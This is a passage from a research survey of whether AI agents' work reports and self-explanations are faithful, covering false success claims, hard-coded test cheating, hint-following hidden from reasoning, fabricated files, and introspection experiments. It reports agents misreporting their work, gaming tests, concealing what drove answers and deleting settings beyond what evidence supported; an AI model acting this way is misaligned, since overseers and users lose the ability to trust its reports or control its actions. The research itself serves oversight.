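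False denials are more serious than omissions, because a reader who is told "this file never ran" has less reason to look further than one who is told nothing. The denials may still have been honest mistakes. In one trial, an agent wrote that it shouldn't run the file and then triggered it through a routine step. An agent in that position could easily report that it had avoided the danger.

Inspecting the workspace afterwards wouldn't always have exposed the error. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker. In one trial where the code never ran, the agent happened to save its own output in the marker's place, making it look as if the code had run. Only the outside monitor showed whether the code had run in these cases. The experiment had only six trials per model and ran every agent on the same software, so its percentages may not carry over to other kinds of work.

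### How often reports are false

A later study of the same collection, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), examines the rate that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't measure. One researcher compared each of 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

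This figure counts a report with one overstatement among ten accurate claims the same as a report that is wrong throughout. It could also be too low, because the researchers didn't count a claim against the agent when the evidence needed to judge it was missing. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents.

In a much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for places where a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes, usually by announcing success too early. The episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving misreporting grew.

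In the 1,504 episodes of any kind where the conversation showed a resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% and after the developer pushed back in 91%. These data don't include false claims that no developer noticed.

Benchmarks avoid this gap because software can check the result of every task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer-service requests. In the settings where only the agent could act, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. In a telecom setting where the simulated customer could also act, it did so in only 3%, probably because the customer can tell the agent when their phone still doesn't work.

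These figures are shares of failures, so the reliability of a success claim also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time, claims success in 46% of those failures, and always claims success when it succeeds. Over 100 tasks, it would make an average of 83.8 success claims, of which 13.8, or about one in six, would be false. If the agent rarely failed, the same 46% rate would make a much smaller share of its success claims false.

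Some tests find few false reports. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 combinations of model and agent software through six small coding scenarios, three times each. Parikh compared the final message with the command log to look for claims of passing tests when no tests had run, destructive commands the agent never mentioned, and edits followed by almost no report. Most combinations did none of these in 18 runs. Google's Gemini CLI did one of them in five runs and Claude Code in two. The scenarios were short, and the three faults are much narrower than the overstatements that Yang, He and colleagues counted, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that blatant mismatches are less common than claims that go slightly beyond the evidence.

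The evidence from actual mishaps is patchier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on protecting files from agents, collected published reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, and found that the agent gave a false account in 11% of them, for example with fake test results or invented recovery steps. The Replit agent's claim about rollbacks would fit in this group. But people publish incidents they find striking, and many reports may not include the agent's account, so 11% is a poor guide to how often agents mislead people after an accident.

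Checking reports with another model still requires a log. Advani tried five models as judges and found them unreliable, partly because they relied on confident closing language. Yang, He and colleagues had more success with a checker that compared each claim with the records and looked for common types of error. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, while the same model found 60% when given a one-line request to find them.

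### What changes when someone asks

The best evidence that asking can help comes from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026). Ghosh gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The agents passed 55 times, each time by writing code that treated one test input as a special case.

The two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special case unprompted. In most cases they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 named the special case. So an agent that volunteers nothing about an act may still describe it accurately when asked soon afterward.

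The conditions favoured accurate reporting, because the sessions were short, the whole conversation was still in the context, and the question invited disclosure without accusing anyone. All three models also came from one company, which matters because disclosure varies a great deal between models.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models similar impossible tasks and required a report as part of each task. Five of the models cheated, in a total of 467 runs. Two models then judged the transcripts: xAI's Grok 4.7, which wasn't among the seven, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the five that cheated. They agreed that the report explained the conflict clearly in 30% of these runs and misrepresented the code as following the specification in 22%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. Google's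 Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never explained the conflict clearly. The two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs.

It isn't clear whether Ghosh got fuller disclosure because of the question or because of the models. Running Ghosh's question on Gemini 3.6 Flash would help settle this.

Questions after an accident tend to be less neutral. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when someone blames them for a fault they didn't cause in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each of 365 tasks, the agent either inherited correct work or completed and verified some itself. A later message blamed that work for a new problem. The facts that would have cleared the agent were in systems it couldn't access, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

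Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame least often, in 3.5% of runs, and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, most often, in 68.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 41%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate settings for a fault and asked the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate was available but deleted the settings anyway, which took the site off its encrypted connection.

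An agent that accepts a false accusation gives a false report of its own actions that looks candid. Mao and colleagues took two models that often accepted such accusations and added a standing rule that the agent must have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The rule cut the models' scores for false confessions by more than half.

### Which claims fail most

Agents misreport their results far more often than their actions. Yang, He and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. Developers may be quicker to notice a feature that doesn't work than a misdescribed edit, so the true gap could be smaller.

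A similar pattern appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents. The record failed to support nine of the agents' final reports, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The agents made these admissions without being accused, which makes them better evidence than the confessions that Mao and colleagues obtained.

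The claims that fail are often based on work the agent actually did. The first example below comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and the others come from Yang, He and colleagues.

| The agent's claim | What the record showed |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The agent had searched through the test files but never run them |
| "All clean" | A code checker had run, but the agent had filtered its output down to a line that couldn't show whether it found errors |
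| "Done" | 225 tests had passed, but the agent had sent the changes to the wrong place |
| "deployed and healthy" | The health check applied to the previous version of the software |

In the last three cases, the agent really had run a check, sent the changes or seen a healthy result, so a reader who checked only that would have found no error. The error was in treating this as proof of the result the user cared about. A report that all tests pass can also be true but misleading. In many of the runs that Ozer and Nti studied, the tests passed because the agent had changed the program to fit a faulty test.

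A false report doesn't by itself show an intent to deceive. The agent that called a deployment healthy had a real health check result but attributed it to the wrong version, which could have been an honest mistake. Other cases are harder to explain as mistakes. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't obtain a document, so they wrote a fake one, such as a medical record, saved it under the requested filename and treated it as the downloaded original. The paper calls this deception. But the log shows only that the agent made the file and presented it as something else, and a model trained to finish tasks might do that without trying to influence what the user believes.

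An agent's reasoning can rule out some explanations for an inaccurate report. In 34% of the cheating runs that Ozer and Nti examined, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, then either left the conflict out of its report or misrepresented the code. Ignorance can't explain those reports, because the agents had the relevant fact in their context. Reasoning that also included a decision to hide the conflict from the user would be much stronger evidence of intent.

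## Do the reasons a model gives match what drove its behaviour?

Researchers have to run experiments to check an agent's stated reason for what it did, which is called a self-explanation. Most of these experiments test whether the self-explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what in fact caused the behaviour. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with explanations that people have written. Neither method provides any evidence of what happened inside the model.

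An agent might say it deleted a folder because the name contained the word "temp", or because it had confirmed that no program was using the folder. The second reason is much better, but it could be false and the first true. A convincing explanation can also hide a mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when the answer it supported was wrong.

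### Changing one thing

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the basic test of faithfulness, which compares two runs of a model. The experimenter records the model's decision on a prompt, then changes one factor in the prompt and runs the model again to get a new decision and an explanation. The explanation passes if it mentions the factor when the change altered the decision, and leaves it out when the change made no difference.

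Suppose an agent leaves a folder called `archive` alone. An experimenter then renames the folder `temp_old`, changes nothing else, runs the agent again and asks it to explain what it did.

| | The explanation mentions the name | It doesn't mention the name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent now deletes the folder | Faithful on this point | Leaves out a cause |
| The agent still leaves it alone | Names something that made no difference | Faithful on this point |

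Passing the test shows only that the agent reported the factor the experimenter changed. The agent could correctly mention the folder's name and still leave out a README file that mattered more.

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise three objections to the comparison. Two identical runs can end differently because of randomness. A model can also react to something as trivial as a missing comma, so a new name might change the decision for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Finally, the model may rely on what it learned in training, which no edit to the prompt can remove. Running each version many times averages out the randomness, and trying several names shows whether the meaning matters. Influences from training are much harder to test this way.

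### Hints in exam questions

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, because software can easily tell when an answer has changed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models cues such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention the cues.

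Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought can still leave out what changed the answer.

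Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option from a different one. The main measure was

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

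Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning behind each of the 10,276 influenced answers had relied on the hint. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on a model's size and heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
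| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to disclose the influence of an expert's opinion or of an answer they had supposedly given earlier. Both kinds of influence are common in agents' sessions, where a model constantly reads its own earlier output and the user's opinions.

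These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young also tried first accepting any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sending only the rest to a panel of models. For the professor hint, this gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the other method. A model can mention the professor without admitting that it followed the professor's opinion, and the two methods treat such cases differently. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, was also far above the earlier one. Young's more explicit hints or broader judging standard could explain much of the gap.

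Young then compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, using a rough keyword count. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young calls this systematic suppression, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Nobody had asked the models about hints, and a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. The gap still matters to anyone who can read only the final answer.

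Redwood Research, an AI-safety research organisation, later tested thirty models, including much newer ones. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints, which would make the test useless, but Redwood Research found that every model still followed them to some extent. In one version, a black square marked each correct answer in the examples and then a wrong option in the real question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the square 24% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned them, although the older GPT-5 had been fairly good at doing so. The judge could read only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

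All thirty models were more likely to disclose a hint they had followed when the hint was wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood Research removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. A model can usually find a sound argument for a correct answer, but may have little besides the hint to support a wrong one. The result is mildly encouraging because mishaps often begin with a misleading cue, though a model can also find sound-looking arguments for a wrong answer.

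In one question, an 87-year-old hospital patient who understands her situation refuses insulin. The prompt included grading code that accepted only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 argued repeatedly for option C, letting her refuse, but noted that the code accepted only B and then answered B. Its visible answer gave the need for an independent evaluation of her capacity as the reason, and didn't mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the response faithful because the code appeared in the reasoning, but Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful. Someone who saw only the visible answer would have had no reason to suspect that the code had influenced it.

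Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's reasoning as a good reflection of what it goes on to do. That can be true even if the reasoning omits some causes of the behaviour. A model that writes "I'll choose B" and then chooses B has predicted its behaviour correctly, even if it doesn't mention the hint that led it to choose B.

### Asking the model why

In most hint experiments, researchers don't question the model afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, which makes their experiment closer to asking an agent about its own mishap. They planted a reason in the model's chain of thought, let the model act on it, and then asked why it had acted that way.

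Researchers asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included Albert Einstein in over 99% of their lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence itself. Some of these sentences gave an extreme reason, a hatred of humans, while others gave a more plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists with the expected item fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

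The next question was why the model hadn't mentioned Einstein. An answer counted as disclosure if it presented the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they often gave an unrelated one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Some answers referred to the planted text, so it was evidently still in the context.

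The figures for extreme reasons are probably weak evidence about ordinary accidents. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, so a model may avoid repeating such a sentence even if it could identify it as the cause. The plausible reasons are closer to what might cause a mishap, such as assuming that a folder was temporary. Disclosure rates for these reasons differed widely between models, and DeepSeek-R1's rate is probably too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every planted run, including the 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists that still contained the item. If all its disclosures came from the other runs, the true rate would be about 63%.

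The researchers also put the same instruction in the user's prompt. The model then correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. So an explanation may be more reliable when the behaviour was caused by an explicit instruction than when it was caused by the model's own passing thought.

### Fluent self-criticism

An agent that analyses its own failings in detail can seem to understand them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compared the quality of such analysis with that of the judgments behind it. Six models read three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote the most formal answer, and the oldest wrote about ice-hockey tickets.

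Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. With no background information, Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and DeepSeek V4 got 23%. DeepSeek's average stated confidence was nevertheless 88%, and it attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions.

In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained the word "stereotype" or a related form, and 108 began by thanking the user. Lee concludes that DeepSeek V4 was both the best at naming the bias and the most strongly influenced by it.

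The amount of self-criticism seems to depend more on a model's style than on how often it is wrong. DeepSeek's low accuracy gave it more mistakes to criticise, but GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, and used the word "stereotype" in only 2 of its 114 explanations. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from three short texts and a word count that doesn't separate self-blame from other uses of the word.

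DeepSeek's diagnosis of stereotyping may have been correct. It did tend to attribute the formal answer to an older writer, which can reasonably be called stereotyping. But DeepSeek made the diagnosis only after learning the true ages, and anyone who saw the texts, the wrong guesses and the right answers could have made it too. The diagnosis also couldn't improve the model's later guesses, because each session started afresh.

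Lee also found that Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt described the texts as coming from a community-college biology final. A neutral description had no effect, so the college label influenced the model's choices. Checking whether the model's explanations of the additional errors mention the label could provide a proper test of faithfulness.

### Changing the words and not the situation

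"I panicked" describes a state, so an experimenter can't test it by changing one factor and seeing whether the decision changes. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested such reports by keeping an agent's situation the same and changing only the language around it.

Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. They didn't know the task was impossible. With each action, the model had to describe its state in words and rate its distress from 1 to 7. In half of the main runs, the model could also use a tool called `reset_state`, described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state. In the other half, it had a tool for checking the system's status, described in plain technical terms. Neither tool affected the task.

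After the models used the reset tool, their distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". Its ratings fell by an average of 1.48 points after the reset tool and not at all after the status check. The comparison with the status check matters because a model might use either tool when its rating is unusually high, and the rating would then tend to fall anyway.

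Szeider also tested the tool's description separately from the message it returned. The soothing description with a neutral message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as when both were soothing. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on the task didn't remove the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the reset tool when given that instruction.

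The reports may still have been faithful, despite the paper's title. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really feel less pain. In the same way, the description may have changed something inside the model, and its reports of that change may have been correct. Szeider leaves this possibility open. Experiments that plant a concept directly in a model's hidden states are better suited to testing whether such reports are faithful.

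On either reading, the ratings did not indicate how the task was going. Similarly, an agent that tells a furious user it panicked may be reflecting the language of the conversation, regardless of what happened when it ran the command.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can leave out a cause and still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative explanations are, on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

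In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the answer. It then predicts what the first model will decide about another patient, who differs in one or two details. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. If Acc is the share of predictions that turn out right, then

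$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanation. The normalised version therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

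If the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 79 with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30%. A value of 100% would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. This is strong evidence that self-explanations have some value.

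However, an explanation might help just by pointing out which facts about a patient matter, even if it reveals nothing about the particular model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, normalised gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

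The advantage is consistent but small. It suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so any capable model that reads the case can supply most of what makes these explanations useful.

Even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the predictor's errors uncorrected. Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models' answers were partly random, but this wasn't the main reason. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have corrected 77.8% of the errors, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. The measure can also miss a cause that stays the same from case to case, such as the wording of the question, because an explanation can leave it out without making the predictions worse.

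For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

The timing of an explanation may matter too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small models questions about short passages and had another model predict their answers to further questions on the same passages. Explanations written after the answer improved the predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 points for reasoning written before it. Much of the benefit from reasoning remained when one model's reasoning was used to predict another's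 answers, so the reasoning helped partly by giving information about the passage.

Hong and Roth also tried an explanation that came from software rather than from the model. The software altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that most affected the model's answer. Giving the predictor this information improved its predictions by 10 to 17 points, several times more than the model's own account after the event did.

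### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

Another approach is to ask the model for an explanation that can be tested directly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. It then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own verdict would change. Finally, it classified the edited version. The measure of faithfulness was the share of texts for which the verdict did change:

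$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's verdict on a text *x*, *x′* is the edited text, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

Larger models did better. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The larger models' edits also fell more often on the words that people had marked as important. These models belong to older generations and the tasks were simple classifications, so the trend may not continue in current agents.

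A high flip rate is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because anyone who writes well can turn a positive review into one that nearly any reader will classify as negative. Larger models may simply be better editors. One could separate editing skill from self-knowledge by checking whether a model's edits change its own verdict more often than an equally capable model's verdict.

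When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched people's explanations better, but they changed the verdict less often. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful. In 12 of 20 settings, edits changed the verdict most often when the model classified and edited in the same conversation, which slightly supports questioning an agent in its original session.

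### From many questions to one mishap

After a mishap, an investigator has only one explanation of one event. If explanations help readers on average but one in fifteen badly misleads them, the investigator can't tell from the average whether this explanation is misleading.

Mishaps are also unusual by definition. An agent might check whether a folder is in use before deleting it in 99 sessions out of 100, and skip the check in the other one. The statement "I always check first" would predict the agent's behaviour very well and score very well on a test like that of Mayne and colleagues, but it would be wrong about the one session that someone wants explained.

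A hint experiment plants one cue in a short prompt, while an agent's session may contain thousands of lines that could have influenced a command. The models in the prediction study also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, whereas an agent facing an angry user may have one. Mayne and colleagues leave open how such an incentive would change their results.

The method is more useful for investigating a single mishap than the averages are. Suppose an agent deletes a folder and blames the folder's name. An investigator with a copy of the session can return to the point before the deletion, rename the folder and run the agent many times, which is called resampling. If the agent deletes the folder in 40 of 100 runs with the old name and in 2 of 100 with the new one, the name accounts for about 38 of every 40 deletions, and the explanation is probably right. If it deletes the folder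 in 4 runs with the old name and 3 with the new one, the name accounts for at most about one deletion in four, and the investigator needs to look for another cause. The investigator can't run this test if the agent says only that it panicked, because there is nothing specific to change.

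## Can a model observe its own internal states?

A researcher with access to a model's hidden states can test a claim such as "I panicked" more directly by altering those states and checking whether the model's report changes too. Such experiments test whether models can introspect, which means reporting an internal state because of that state rather than inferring it from visible text.

### What "I panicked" would require

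*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. An agent's statement "I panicked" would have to meet all four to count as introspection.

**Accuracy.** The agent's description must be true. "Panicked" is accurate only if Replit's agent was in some state that the word fits, and nobody has identified such a state in it.

**Grounding** requires the description to depend causally on the state. If the agent had been in a different state when it ran the command, it would have given a different answer. A model that says "I panicked" after every deletion fails this condition even when it happens to be right.

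**Internality** requires the state to influence the report through processes inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. An agent that reads in its transcript that it deleted a database during a freeze can infer that it panicked, but anyone else could infer the same from the transcript.

To observe an internal state, a model must represent the fact that it is in that state (**metacognitive representation**), because merely being in the state is not enough. Suppose a researcher stimulates the part of a model that represents love and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the most likely next word. A panic-like state could produce the word "panicked" in the same way, without the model representing anything about itself.

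Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this last condition directly. The main experiment comes closer because the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, and pushing it towards the word "love" isn't enough to make it answer "yes".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even a correct "yes" to the question of whether a model's activations were altered does not establish introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. It would be right every time, but it would no more monitor itself than a smoke alarm does. Self-monitoring matters for theories of introspection, but someone investigating a mishap could use a reliable report without it. For the investigator, accuracy, grounding and internality matter more.

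### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main method is called concept injection. It works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records the hidden state at one layer just before the model replies.
2. The researcher does the same for many other words and subtracts the average. What remains is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its network, and that some trials will be controls with no injection.
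4. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, software adds *v* to its hidden states.

The addition in the last step is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is the original hidden state and *α* sets the strength of the injection. The conversation never mentions bread, so a model that names it can't have got it from the text.

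A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Injecting the same concepts before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make the model say "yes" more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to agree.

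With these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". If 50 of 100 trials contain an injection, the model correctly reports 10 and misses 40. It also answers "no" in all 50 control trials, so only 50 of its 90 "no" answers are right. In one missed trial, the researcher injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The model did much worse when nobody explained the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. A question about a mishap is closer to this version of the experiment, because nobody tells the agent which internal event to look for.

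Even when the model correctly identified an injected concept, its reports contained details that nobody could check. When the concept was "constellations", the model said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. The experiment can confirm that the model identified the concept, but not that Orion or the Big Dipper appeared there.

### Noticing that something is odd

Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models with downloadable weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, and Llama's from 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm in the controls, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for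 Llama.

Naming the injected concept was much harder. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of coherent answers at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When they guessed wrong, both models tended to give common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words similar to the injected concept. Similar words would have been more likely if the models had detected some of the concept's content.

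Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection just before the model began to answer. Qwen still detected injections at almost the same rate, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Some of its earlier correct answers had therefore come from the injection continuing to push it towards the word, as in the "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then make up what it was about.

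Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even in a setting where detection worked well, the altered model said it could feel hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald regard the effect as real at the layers used in that setting.

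Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an altered hidden state from an odd prompt. In some trials they injected a concept into the model's hidden states, and in others they only told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in both cases. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when they were given a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt. The researchers conclude that these models may be detecting irregularity in general, though they don't claim to show that models can't introspect.

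The ability to detect an unusual internal state would help with only some mishaps. An agent that deletes a live folder after mistaking it for a temporary one may be in an ordinary state when it does so. An agent that detects something unusual but can't identify it may say it "panicked" because that is a stock explanation for a rash act.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other experiments test self-knowledge without altering the model while it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the best-known one, by Binder and colleagues. They trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Since the second model had those records, Binder and colleagues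 concluded that the first had access to something beyond them, which philosophers call privileged access.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the two models may differ in their training data or in how they generalise. The first model would then have an advantage in predicting itself even without introspecting. According to Lindsey's summary, their tests found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and have no further advantage when predicting themselves.

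This objection also applies to Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over those from other model families. The advantage may reflect similarity rather than self-observation.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model could also predict its own behavior by simulation, working out what it would do by starting to do it. This is a good way to predict what it would do, but relying on it to explain a past action is risky. If an agent nearly always checks whether a folder is in use, its simulation would probably include that check, so it would report having checked even when asked about a session in which it hadn't.

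### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model might fail to report a change because the information is no longer in its hidden states, or because it is there but doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the hidden states.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight small and medium-sized models, for example by adding noise to a hidden state, and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was

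$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

where *g* is how strongly an answer indicates a change. A perfect reporter scores 1. A model that guesses, or that always says "yes", scores 0.5. In the main set of 11,216 paired trials, the models scored about 0.5007.

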